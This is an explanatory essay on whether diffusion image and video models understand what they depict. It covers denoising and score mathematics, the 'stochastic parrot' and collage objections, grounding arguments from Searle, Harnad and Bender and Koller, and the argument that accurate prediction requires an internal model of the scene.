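# Do diffusion models understand anything? The "stochastic parrot" objection and the replies to it

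## How diffusion models work and what the parrot objection claims

A diffusion model is a computer program that generates images, video or other data by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Examples include Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the technique in 2015. Jonathan Ho's group at Berkeley improved it in 2020, and within a few years diffusion models could turn a typed sentence into a convincing photograph or a short film.

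People disagree about whether such a model understands anything about what it depicts. Given a picture of a glass tipping off a table, a video model may generate a clip in which the glass drops and shatters. Sceptics say the model is copying or blending its training data, which contained many falling glasses. Their opponents answer that predicting how a scene looks and moves from frame to frame requires some internal model of the scene. The sceptics' best-known slogan is "stochastic parrot", which the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors coined in 2021 to describe language models. The slogan needs some explanation before anyone can apply it to a model that removes noise from pictures.

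### Training the denoiser

Training starts from a real image, written as a long list of numbers x0 (for a grey picture, one brightness value per pixel). The training program draws a second list of the same length, ε, in which every entry is an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It multiplies that list by a noise level σ and adds it to the image:

x = x0 + σε

At a small σ the picture looks grainy, and at a large σ nothing recognisable remains. The program picks a new σ and ε each time, so one network trains at every noise level. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, write the same step as √ᾱ·x0 + √(1−ᾱ)·ε, where ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0, so the image fades as the noise grows. Dividing by √ᾱ gives the formula above with σ = √((1−ᾱ)/ᾱ), so the two conventions differ only in scale.

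The denoiser D is a neural network that takes the noisy image and the noise level and returns an estimate of the clean image. Its training loss is the squared error of that estimate,

L = E ‖D(x, σ) − x0‖²

where E stands for the average over training images, noise draws and noise levels. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights, a little at a time, to bring L down. Many implementations train the network to estimate the noise ε instead, and Kamb and Ganguli describe that version. The task is the same, because anyone who has x and an estimate of ε gets an estimate of x0 by subtraction.

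At high noise, many clean images could have produced the same x. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of these images, weighted by their probability given x and written E[x0|x], so an ideal denoiser returns a blurry image.

*Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of a dataset with only two training "images", each a single number, +1 and −1. For this dataset the weighted average is tanh(x/σ²), where x is the noisy value and σ is the noise level. If x = 1 and σ = 2, the ideal estimate is about 0.24, because with so much noise a reading of 1 is only weak evidence that the original was +1. At σ = 0.5, the same reading gives an estimate of 0.999.

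### The score, and how an image comes out of noise

The denoiser's estimate fixes a second quantity, the score. Write p_σ(x) for the probability density of noisy images at level σ. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, that is, the direction in which a small change to x makes x more probable fastest. The two are linked by

∇ log p_σ(x) = (E[x0|x] − x) / σ²

The equation follows from the fact that the density p_σ is an average of bell curves, one centred on each possible clean image. Differentiating the curve centred on x0 multiplies it by (x0 − x)/σ². The derivative of a logarithm also requires dividing by p_σ(x), which gives an average of (x0 − x)/σ² weighted by the probability of each x0 given x. This is the right-hand side. Statisticians call the equation Tweedie's formula. It says that the score is the arrow from the noisy image to the ideal denoiser's estimate, divided by the variance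 of the noise. A trained denoiser only approximates E[x0|x], so the score computed from it is also approximate.

Chen compares the score to a force field pulling on gas particles. In the two-point world, the field is weak at high noise and strong at low noise. At σ = 0.2, the score is about +20 at x = 0.2 and about −20 at x = −0.2, so the field pulls a particle just right of the middle strongly toward +1 and one just left of it strongly toward −1.

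Generation runs the process from the other end. The sampler, the procedure that calls the denoiser over and over, begins with pure noise at the highest σ and no image at all. It computes the denoiser's estimate, moves x part of the way towards it, lowers σ, and repeats. In a simple deterministic version, the step from σ to a smaller σ′ is

x′ = D(x, σ) + (σ′/σ)(x − D(x, σ))

If σ′ is nine-tenths of σ, x keeps nine-tenths of its distance from the estimate. (Other samplers add a little fresh noise at each step.) Early estimates are blurry and fix little more than the broad layout. As the layout becomes clearer, fewer clean images are compatible with x, so their average sharpens and detail appears. Different starting noise changes the early averages and leads to a different picture.

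No training image enters this loop. Anything a model retains from its training data is stored in its weights, and only experiments can show in what form. The mathematics gives the sceptics some support. Kamb and Ganguli point out that a denoiser that fitted its finite training set perfectly would generate only training images. Real networks don't fit it perfectly, and much of the argument about novelty concerns how they fall short.

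### Text, compression and video

To make a model follow prompts, engineers train it on images with captions. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the caption c into numbers that the denoiser takes as an extra input. The denoiser's ideal estimate becomes E[x0|x, c], the average over images that fit both the noisy picture and the caption. Most text-to-image samplers also run the denoiser without the caption, then push the estimate further in the direction the caption moved it, so that the result matches the prompt more closely.

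Running diffusion on every pixel takes a lot of computation. In 2022 Robin Rombach and colleagues published the design behind Stable Diffusion, which adds a latent autoencoder, a separate network that compresses an image into a smaller code, called a latent, and expands the code back into an image. Diffusion then runs on the codes, so x0 in the formulas above stands for a code, and the autoencoder expands only the finished code into an image. This complicates any statement about what "the model" has learned, because the denoiser determines the layout while the autoencoder supplies much of the fine texture.

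For video, x0 is a whole stack of frames. The denoiser processes them together and passes information between them, because a clip would incur a high loss if a chair changed shape from one frame to the next, even if each frame looked fine alone. If the model also receives the first frame as an input, it generates a continuation of that frame, called a rollout. At high noise, the ideal estimate is an average over all the futures compatible with that first frame. As the sampler removes noise, it reaches one of those futures, and a different draw of noise may lead to another.

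Some recent systems use a variant called flow matching, in which the network estimates the velocity that carries noise to data. With Gaussian noise, simple algebra converts that velocity into a denoiser's estimate, so the same explanation applies to these systems.

### What Bender and her co-authors claimed

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a conference paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Shmargaret Shmitchell. Most of the paper is about the problems with building ever larger language models: the energy they consume, the prejudices in text scraped from the internet, and the research effort that goes into beating benchmarks. The parrot comparison appears late in the paper, in a passage on why readers take machine text for meaningful speech. The passage describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly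 stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of how the forms combine and "without any reference to meaning".

Just before that sentence, they made a stronger and more specific denial. They argued that a language model's text has no communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind behind it, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Earlier in the paper they gave two further reasons. First, researchers who removed accidental cues from language-understanding tests had shown how much the models' success depended on those cues. Second, a language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contains only forms. Bender and Alexander Koller had already made this second argument with a story about an eavesdropping octopus.

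Bender put it more bluntly to reporters. She told Tech Brew (2021) that the metaphor was about not being fooled by well-formed English from a machine that has "just reproduced the patterns". She told the University of Washington, her employer, that such a system "has no idea what it's saying".

All of this is about text. Bender and colleagues defined a language model as a system trained to predict strings, and the models they discussed, such as BERT and GPT-3, fit that definition. Their paper mentions image datasets as further examples of data that contain stereotypes, but it does not argue that a network trained on photographs lacks a model of what they show. Calling an image generator a parrot requires a new argument, because words are linked to their meanings by convention among speakers, while the shape in a photograph of a cup comes from the cup itself.

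### From parrot to collage

Critics of image generators have made the same objection by calling them collage tools. On 13 January 2023 three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, the image-generation company Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in a federal court in California. Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) calls Stable Diffusion "merely a complex collage tool" and "a 21st-century collage tool", a phrase that newspapers and lawyers picked up.

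In the document, the lawyers alleged that the model works out and stores, for each training image, the series of denoising steps that rebuilds it. They described the trained model as a form of lossy compression, comparable to a folder holding billions of JPEG files. They conceded that an output is unlikely to match any particular training image closely because, they said, the system can only "interpolate latent images into hybrid images". They also claimed that such a system can never reach a human-like understanding of a word like "dog".

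This account of the mechanism is unreliable. Training draws fresh noise every time and makes small adjustments to a single set of weights that all the images share. It doesn't store a series of steps. Generation begins from a random latent, and a latent is not a stored training picture. To support their claims about interpolation, the lawyers cited a demonstration from Ho's 2020 paper, in which the researchers added noise to two photographs of faces, blended them and denoised the blend. A diffusion model can be used this way, but a user who types a prompt supplies no photographs to blend. Within weeks, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) wrote that the collage label "may not capture how such generators actually work".

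Although the lawyers' description is faulty, Stable Diffusion's weights may still contain recoverable copies of training images, because a network can memorise pictures without storing them as separate files. The lawyers were right that what the model can depict depends on its training images, but this is true of anything that learns from pictures and doesn't show what the learner does with them.

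The court has not settled the question either. In July 2023 Judge William Orrick said he was inclined to throw out "almost everything", according to Law360's *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*. That October he dismissed all but one claim but let the artists amend their complaint. In August 2024 he found it plausible, on the amended complaint, that the model itself could be an infringing copy and that distributing it could amount to distributing the artists' works. JIPEL, a New York University law journal, noted that both theories depend on whether the protected works are inside the system in some form, which Orrick left for summary judgment.

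That stage has been delayed repeatedly. On 28 September 2026 Orrick moved the hearing on summary judgment and class certification to 29 September 2027, with no trial date (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026). Copyright claims remain against four defendants, now including the video company Runway, and Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these suits, no ruling on summary judgment is expected before the end of 2027.

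### Four claims in one slogan

Put the parrot passage next to the complaint and "it understands nothing" turns out to cover at least four claims.

One claim is that the model's outputs reproduce training examples or recognisable parts of them. Researchers can check this by comparing outputs with the training set, and they can accept the result without taking a view about minds.

Another claim is that a diffusion model only interpolates, meaning that everything it makes lies between training examples. This claim is indefinite until someone specifies the space in which the outputs lie between the examples, as the face demonstration in the complaint shows. Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel gave what Joseph Saveri Law Firm described as two translucent faces stacked on top of each other, while the denoised blend gave one convincing face. The lawyers called the two methods equivalent. That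 may be right for a claim about derivative works, but the difference between the methods is most of what a claim about understanding needs to explain. The same problem arises with two training videos, one of a ball rolling at one metre per second and one of a ball rolling at three. The midpoint in pixels is a clip with two translucent balls, whereas the midpoint in speed is a clip of a single ball rolling at two metres per second.

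A third claim is that the network has no internal model of the scene. On this view, either nothing inside the network represents the scene state (the positions, speeds, sizes and supports that determine what happens next), or something does but the network doesn't use it to produce the output. The second possibility matters because a quantity that a researcher can read out of a network's activations may play no part in what the network generates.

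The last claim is that the outputs mean nothing to the system. When it generates a picture of a dog, it doesn't intend anything by the picture or refer to any dog, and it has no stake in getting the dog right. This claim is the closest to Bender's remark about a system with no idea of what it is saying.

These claims come apart, as a few cases show, some of them deliberately far from diffusion models.

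| Case | It copies | It only interpolates | It has no internal model | Its outputs mean nothing to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that returns the nearest stored photograph | True | False | True | True |
| Kamb and Ganguli's local denoiser | False for whole images, true for small patches | True, if mixing patches counts | True of the object as a whole | True |
| The physics engine in a video game | False | False | False | True |
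| A human forger repainting a Vermeer | True | False | False | False |

The local denoiser in the second row is a mathematical idealisation in which each pixel depends only on its own neighbourhood in the noisy image. Every pixel drifts towards the training patch that best fits its surroundings, producing a mosaic that matches no training image. On small pictures of clothing, some of these mosaics have too many limbs, because a small neighbourhood doesn't show how many there are elsewhere. The images are new, but the denoiser has no model of a garment. Defenders of diffusion models who cite a novel picture as proof of understanding therefore refute the first claim but don't address the third.

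Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they argue that a network has no model because it is interpolating. A network that has seen balls moving at one and three metres per second, and then generates one moving at two, is interpolating in speed. One way to do that is to represent speed and use it. The complaint's test prompt, a dog in a baseball cap eating ice cream, raises a similar difficulty. The lawyers reasoned that training images combining all three were unlikely to exist, so the system could not produce the scene, though a human artist easily could. By their own description, every dog in the results wore a cap, and one seemed to be eating ice cream. One picture is weak evidence, especially when nobody has searched the training set for a match, but it counts against the claim that such a system can never go beyond its training images.

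The physics engine shows how the third claim differs from the fourth. It keeps the position and velocity of every crate in memory and computes the next frame from them, so it has an internal model in the full sense used here, but nobody thinks a falling crate means anything to it. If someone extended the denial of "any model of the world" from text to video, evidence that a video model uses the same kind of scene state would contradict it, but would not contradict the denial of communicative intent. Experiments on outputs and activations can test the first three claims, while the fourth also depends on what a person takes meaning to require.

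## The sceptical case: form without meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020), set out the argument behind the "stochastic parrot" slogan a year before the slogan appeared. The paper claimed that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it gets. At the time, researchers and journalists were crediting language models with "understanding" and "comprehension", and Bender and Koller wanted to show that this was wrong in principle, whatever the models' test scores.

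A lot depends on their definitions. Form is any observable piece of language: marks on a page, the bytes of a text file, the movements of a speaker's mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and it concerns something outside language, for example a window that the speaker would like open. Meaning is the relation between form and intent, written

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which expression e can convey intent i. Understanding is the step from e to i. Listeners take this step with the help of the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever anyone uses it, and of whatever they know about the speaker and the situation.

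### The octopus on the telegraph line

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is extremely intelligent and good at statistics, but it knows no English and has never seen the islands. It listens until it can predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

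Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of them. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in reply to similar messages. A may well accept this, but only because A reads a meaning into the words. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O can't help, because the task requires connecting words to actual sticks and bears.

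Without the story, the argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contains only language.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that shows only one side of it.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller also use the bear episode to predict behaviour, and that prediction has held up poorly. When they put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) pointed out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models by then often gave plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults. Bender and Koller had expected O to fail because people keep finding new things to talk about, so it would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. However,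 a system without understanding in their sense could still answer new messages by learning rules instead of memorising replies.

The numbered argument still stands, since it doesn't depend on how well O performs. Its weak point is the premise about one-sided data. Text about the world reflects some of the world's structure, and a learner may be able to recover part of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) drew small grids out of text characters and used worked examples to teach GPT-3 a few words for position and direction, such as "left" and "north". The model extended what it had learned to new grids and related words, even when the researchers rotated the grid world. A sceptic can answer that GPT-3 needed the worked examples to connect the words to the grid, and that the examples show both sides of that connection.

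### The room and the dictionary

The octopus argument builds on two older ones. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980), a philosopher at Berkeley, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He reads no Chinese, but the rules tell him which characters to pass out in response to the ones that come in, going by their shapes alone. He gets so good at this that people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. A computer that follows the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. Some computer scientists replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and then he would be the whole system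 and still understand no Chinese. He also held that the computer has no understanding at all, not even partial understanding.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the worry a narrower form, the symbol grounding problem. He asked how a symbol could have a meaning for the system that uses it, rather than one that is, as *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) puts it, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would face this problem, because every definition leads to more characters and never to a thing in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the solution Harnad proposed. Some symbols would connect to iconic representations, which preserve the shape an object projects onto the senses, and to categorical representations, which pick out the features that identify a category. He hoped that neural networks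 would supply both.

Searle's argument applies to every program, whatever data it processes. Harnad's applies only to systems that have nothing but symbols, and he thought sensory input was part of the solution. Training a network on photographs therefore doesn't answer Searle's objection, but it may help answer Harnad's.

### Do pictures escape the argument?

Words name things by convention, but the shapes in a photograph come from the things themselves, so a photograph preserves much of their geometry. A nearby cup covers more pixels than an identical one farther away, and an object in front hides what is behind it. In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention the resulting argument that a network may be able to access properties such as shape more directly from images, which resemble what they represent, than from words, which mostly don't.

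A photograph loses some of a scene's geometry, so a small cup close to the camera and a large one farther away can have the same outline. Video recovers some of this information, because near things shift more than far things when the camera moves. Web image collections also contain paintings, cartoons and computer graphics, so a network trained on them learns about dragons much as it learns about dogs.

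Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on English text and, separately, on a very large collection of unlabelled photographs. Someone then shows the model a photograph and asks how many of the dogs in it are jumping. They agreed that the question was unfair because the training data never connected the word "dog" to any dog, and said that this was their point.

Captions supply that connection. Bender and Koller conceded that if text comes with "grounding data of some kind", a learner could conceivably acquire meaning to the extent that the data represents what speakers intend. A caption represents at least the part of this that its writer chose to mention. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) likewise calls models that combine language with other kinds of data a "potential solution" to the grounding problem, but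 warns that much is unknown about how far such models integrate language with the other data.

The octopus argument in its original form therefore fails for text-to-image models, because their training data contains more than language. It does not apply to a video model that never sees a caption, because that model has no linguistic expressions to understand.

A sceptic can respond by widening the definition of form to include patterns of pixels. The network receives a photograph as a grid of brightness values, and nothing in those values shows that a cup produced them. People recognise the cup because they have held cups and drunk from them. On this view, a person has to supply what the pattern is about.

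Searle gave a similar answer to people who proposed putting the computer inside a robot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* relates that he moved his room into the robot, with some of the Chinese symbols coming from a television camera and other symbols driving the motors. The man in the room still only matches shapes. This answer is hard to use against image models in particular, because the signals in an optic nerve carry no labels either. Searle replied that brains have causal powers that no program has just by being a program. That claim is about brains and programs, so it would count against a diffusion model even if every clip the model generated were perfect.

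The sceptic's other defence is that the network lacks action and purpose as well as labels. Bender and Koller drew on research into how children learn to speak. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Babies in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. A diffusion model is an even more passive viewer than these children. It never moves the camera or pushes the glass to see what happens, and it has no purpose that the glass could serve.

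But these findings are about language, where a child has to work out what another person is attending to. They don't show how much a passive viewer can learn about falling objects. A viewer who cannot intervene does have a harder time separating causes from coincidences, though plenty of videos show people pushing, dropping and pouring things.

Coelho Mollo and Millière take passive viewing to its limit in a thought experiment. Millions of people have implants that record, from birth, everything they perceive and every movement they make. A network learns to predict the next few seconds of such a recording. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention the video generator Phenaki as a far simpler system along roughly these lines. The imagined network has no direct contact with the world, because its data comes from people's interactions with the world, but the recordings hold far more information about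 the world's structure than text does. They argue that a text model, an image model and this imaginary one differ only in degree, so "it has only seen patterns" is too coarse a description to settle what a network could have learned.

### Which kinds of grounding a generator could have

Older programs computed with symbols, but neural networks compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore call the updated question the vector grounding problem. The problem is whether a network's internal states can be about things in the world, independently of how people interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of "grounding", which apply to a diffusion model roughly as follows.

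| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Could a diffusion model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Words to perceptions and movements, inside one system | In part: captions tie words to visual features, but the model has no movements |
| Relational | Words to other words | Yes, in the text encoder |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of a word to another speaker's | No, if the model only takes a prompt and returns a picture |
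| Epistemic | Words to a store of facts | Only if the weights count as such a store |
| Referential | A representation to the thing in the world it is about | Disputed |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect representations only to further representations. The same objection applies to Harnad's own solution. If the word "cup" gets its meaning from an inner picture of a cup, something must still make that picture represent a cup. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

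The published version of their argument, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world through a causal connection, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but nothing selected it to do so, so it can't misrepresent fire. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they did, so one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

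Photographs easily give a network the causal connection, but the history of selection is harder to find. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière judged that DALL-E 2 and CLIP, an OpenAI network that learns to match images with captions, were poor candidates for referential grounding because they lacked this history. They said that nothing in this kind of training holds the network to a standard set by the world. They rated some text-only chatbots higher because people reward those models for true answers during fine-tuning. In a later blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they still held that a model that takes in pixels needs the right learning history "to represent more than patterns in pixel space".

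Coelho Mollo and Millière's reasoning may support a more favourable view of video models than the one they hold. They allow that a network trained only to predict moves in a board game could develop internal states that track the board, because tracking the board reduces its errors. They confine this suggestion to domains with strict rules, such as games, but the same could happen when a video model is trained on footage of a glass on a table. If states that track the glass's position and speed lower the denoising loss, training will favour them. Reflection alone cannot show whether a video network has such states.

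Even if it does, it is hard to say what the states represent. The loss compares the network's estimate with a training clip, so a cartoon character who runs off a cliff and hangs in mid-air is as correct a target as footage of a real fall. A state that tracks speed might therefore have the function of tracking speed in clips, and only incidentally in the world. The two functions would be hard to tell apart if the training set contained only real footage. Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, where training favours internal states that help the robot act successfully.

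Referential grounding would also fall short of what many people mean by understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what such grounding is good for if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that grounding is evidence of understanding. A neuron that represents an edge doesn't understand edges, and they would say the same of a grounded network's states.

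### Which premises experiments can test

Several of the sceptics' premises are empirical. Researchers can check what the training data contains, whether a text-only system breaks down when the conversation is about coconuts, and how much of the world's structure text or pixels preserve. They can also test whether passive viewing is enough to learn how things move, and whether training produces internal states that track the scene.

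Other premises are conceptual. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation to communicative intent, Searle denies that running a program could be enough for understanding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière require a history of selection before a state can be about anything. No generated clip, however accurate, could refute these premises. The reasons to accept or reject them are philosophical, such as whether they classify clear cases correctly.

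A sceptic can also move a premise from one group to the other when evidence threatens the argument. Bender and Koller discussed programs that learned to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ones trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. That position is consistent, but a sceptic who responds this way every time a machine succeeds is left with a claim that yields no predictions about what machines can do.

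The definition of meaning matters most for diffusion models, because a network could have an internal model of a scene without any communicative intent, as a video game's physics engine does. The octopus argument therefore gives good support to the view that a network's pictures mean nothing to it, but very little to the view that it has no internal model of the scene.

### Marcus on drawing and understanding

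A sceptic who holds that image generators have no internal model needs evidence from the pictures themselves. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus looked for such evidence in *Form, function, and the giant gulf between drawing a picture and understanding*. He asked whether the generators can produce high-quality images, whether the images match the prompt, and whether the systems understand the world that the images show. He thought the image quality was clearly high, and that only highly trained artists did better. The images sometimes matched the prompt. For example, the generators could draw an astronaut riding a horse but had trouble with a horse riding an astronaut. He argued that the question about understanding was the one that mattered for general intelligence, and that excellent image quality did not answer it.

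Marcus had despaired of testing it until shortly before he wrote. The clearest hint he had seen was an image by the graphic designer Irina Blok, which led his eight-year-old to ask why the coffee didn't fall out of the cup. But he thought that when a prompt asks for something impossible, there is "no fact of the matter" about what the picture should look like. A cup that holds coffee when it shouldn't may show that the model doesn't understand liquids, or it may be a reasonable way to draw a surreal request, and a human artist might have drawn the same thing.

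After a conversation with the philosopher David Chalmers, Marcus tried prompts that did have right answers, about the parts of things and what the parts are for. He asked for a bicycle with labels on the parts that roll on the ground, a person with the parts that hold things in purple, and a white bike with the parts you push with your feet in orange. Stable Diffusion and Craiyon, a small public generator, both did badly. After his first attempt at the purple hands, he made nine more and counted one very marginal success.

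These failures are real, but it's hard to tell which ability is missing. Marcus's prompt requires a system to parse the sentence, work out that it describes pedals, and colour only those orange. Marcus also asked for a white bicycle with green wheels, which requires no knowledge of what wheels do, and the results were poor again. If a generator can't put a named colour on a named part (attribute binding), its failure on "the parts that you push with your feet" is weak evidence about whether it represents what pedals are for. Marcus needed two prompts, one with the word "pedals" and one with the description. A generator that coloured the pedals when the prompt named them, but not when it described their use, would have shown the gap in understanding he was looking for.

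He also reported only a handful of prompts, on generators from 2022, so his results cannot be extended to current ones. But his distinction between drawing a scene and understanding it doesn't depend on those results. A generator might produce a flawless still of a full cup without representing anything about why coffee stays in cups, because a still doesn't have to show what happens next.

A video model has a stricter task. If the first frame shows a glass past the edge of a table with nothing under it, the glass will fall, and researchers can compare the generated continuation with a real one.

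## The case that good prediction needs an internal model

Suppose a video model keeps getting the falling glass right. It receives a first frame and generates a clip in which the glass drops at a realistic rate. It does equally well with mugs and books, on tables that never appeared in its training clips, and objects with something under them stay put. Many researchers think a network could manage this only by using an internal model of the scene. Their reasoning goes like this:

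1. What happens next depends on the scene state: where the glass is, how fast it is moving and what holds it up.
2. The possible states far outnumber the training clips and the answers that a network of limited size could store.
3. A network that predicts accurately across all these states must therefore compute the future from the frame, because it can't look it up.
4. The computation has to give different results for states with different futures, so it must use something inside the network that stands for the state.

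A critic can accept the counting argument and still doubt that the network represents the scene's state. Something in the network has to vary with the scene, but it might be a simpler quantity that happens to give the right answer on the clips people film.

### Sora as a "world simulator"

The idea reached a wide audience on 15 February 2024, when OpenAI announced Sora, a diffusion model that could generate up to a minute of video. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) called scaling such models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". On the announcement page, OpenAI made the stronger claim that Sora was a foundation for models that can "understand and simulate the real world".

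In the clips OpenAI offered as evidence, people and objects kept their places in three-dimensional space as the camera moved. Things that passed behind an obstacle or left the frame often came back looking the same. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man left bite marks in a burger. Prompts that mentioned Minecraft produced footage of the game with a player moving through it. OpenAI said it had built in no assumptions about objects or 3D, and called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale". It admitted that Sora did not accurately model glass shattering, and that food did not always change when someone ate it.

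These clips show that Sora carried some information from frame to frame, since the strokes could not otherwise have stayed put, but they don't show what kind of information. OpenAI chose the examples and didn't report how often Sora got such things right. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) recount in *World Models* how the announcement set off a debate about whether video generators are genuine world models. The debate is partly about what the term means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls it "surprisingly ambiguous", because researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and models of how actions change an environment. A system might be called a world model because its output looks like the world, or because it holds something like the scene state and computes with it. OpenAI's clips are direct evidence only of the first.

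### Two balls and a hundred million collisions

A small example makes the counting step precise. Two solid balls of the same material roll towards each other along a line and collide without losing energy. Four quantities determine the outcome, namely the two speeds and the two sizes. If each can take 100 values, there are 100⁴ = 10⁸ different collisions. A physicist covers all of them with two equations, for the conservation of momentum and of kinetic energy:

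m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ = m₁v₁′ + m₂v₂′

m₁v₁² + m₂v₂² = m₁v₁′² + m₂v₂′²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, v₁ and v₂ are the velocities before the collision (positive to the right), and the primes mark the velocities afterwards. Apart from the solution in which nothing changes, the equations give

v₁′ = ((m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

and the same formula with the labels 1 and 2 exchanged. A ball with twice the radius has eight times the mass. If the small ball comes in at 5 metres per second and the large one at 4, the small ball bounces back at 11 and the large one carries on at 2.

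A network trained on a million of the 10⁸ possible collisions between two balls has seen 1 per cent of the cases. If it predicts the other 99 per cent accurately, it isn't reciting stored answers. A table of all the answers, with two outgoing velocities at 16 bits each, would take up 400 megabytes. That would fit in a network with ten billion 16-bit weights, which occupies 20 gigabytes. But a third ball raises the number of cases to 10¹², even without counting starting positions, and the table to 6 terabytes. Real scenes have many more than three moving parts, so the network must compress.

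A predictor can also compress without finding a law. For balls of given sizes, the outgoing velocities vary linearly with the incoming ones, so a table needs entries for only the lowest and highest speed of each ball, and interpolation gives the results for speeds in between. Radius needs more entries because mass grows with its cube, but if the radii run from 1 to 2 units, ten evenly spaced radii per ball keep the error below 1 per cent of the speed at which the balls approach each other. The table then has 2 × 2 × 10 × 10 = 400 entries instead of 10⁸.

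Within the training range, a viewer would struggle to tell this table's predictions from those of the conservation equations, but outside that range they differ visibly. If the large ball has four times the radius of the small one, and the speeds are again 5 and 4, the small ball should bounce back at about 13 metres per second. Extending the table's straight lines to that size gives about 17.

So the count supports compression, but it doesn't show that the network has compressed the collisions into a law. It better supports the more modest claim that the network has an internal model, even if its rule for collisions is only a good fit. Both the table and the equations take sizes and speeds as inputs, so a network that used either would first have to build such a model by working these out from the pixels. This leaves open whether a network could do well with other inputs.

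### What the theorems prove

Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove that success requires a model. The best-known attempt is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator is anything that responds to disturbances to keep outcomes steady. The paper's examples include airport control and a hunter firing at a passing pheasant. It measures success by the entropy of the outcomes, which grows as they become more varied, so the best regulator is the one that produces the lowest entropy.

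Conant and Ashby's proof starts by supposing that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Making one of those responses more often would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator was not optimal after all. Every response an optimal regulator makes to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and always making the same response would work equally well. The simplest optimal regulator does this, so its response is a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system, and concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

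That is a weak sense of "model". John Wentworth pointed out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator that copied the state to its output would qualify. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the state perfectly from the start, whereas a video network has to work it out from pixels. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) connects good regulation with having and updating beliefs about the environment. But its theorem shows only that an observer can interpret the agent this way, and a simpler interpretation may make more sense.

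Wentworth also proved a stronger version. His regulator sees some data and stores a summary of it before receiving a second input that determines its task. He assumed that the summary must be as small as possible, and that the tasks are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities for the system's states call for different actions in at least one task. The summary then has to contain exactly the probabilities of those states given the data, which is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. This conclusion depends on memory being limited and on the task being unknown when the summary is stored.

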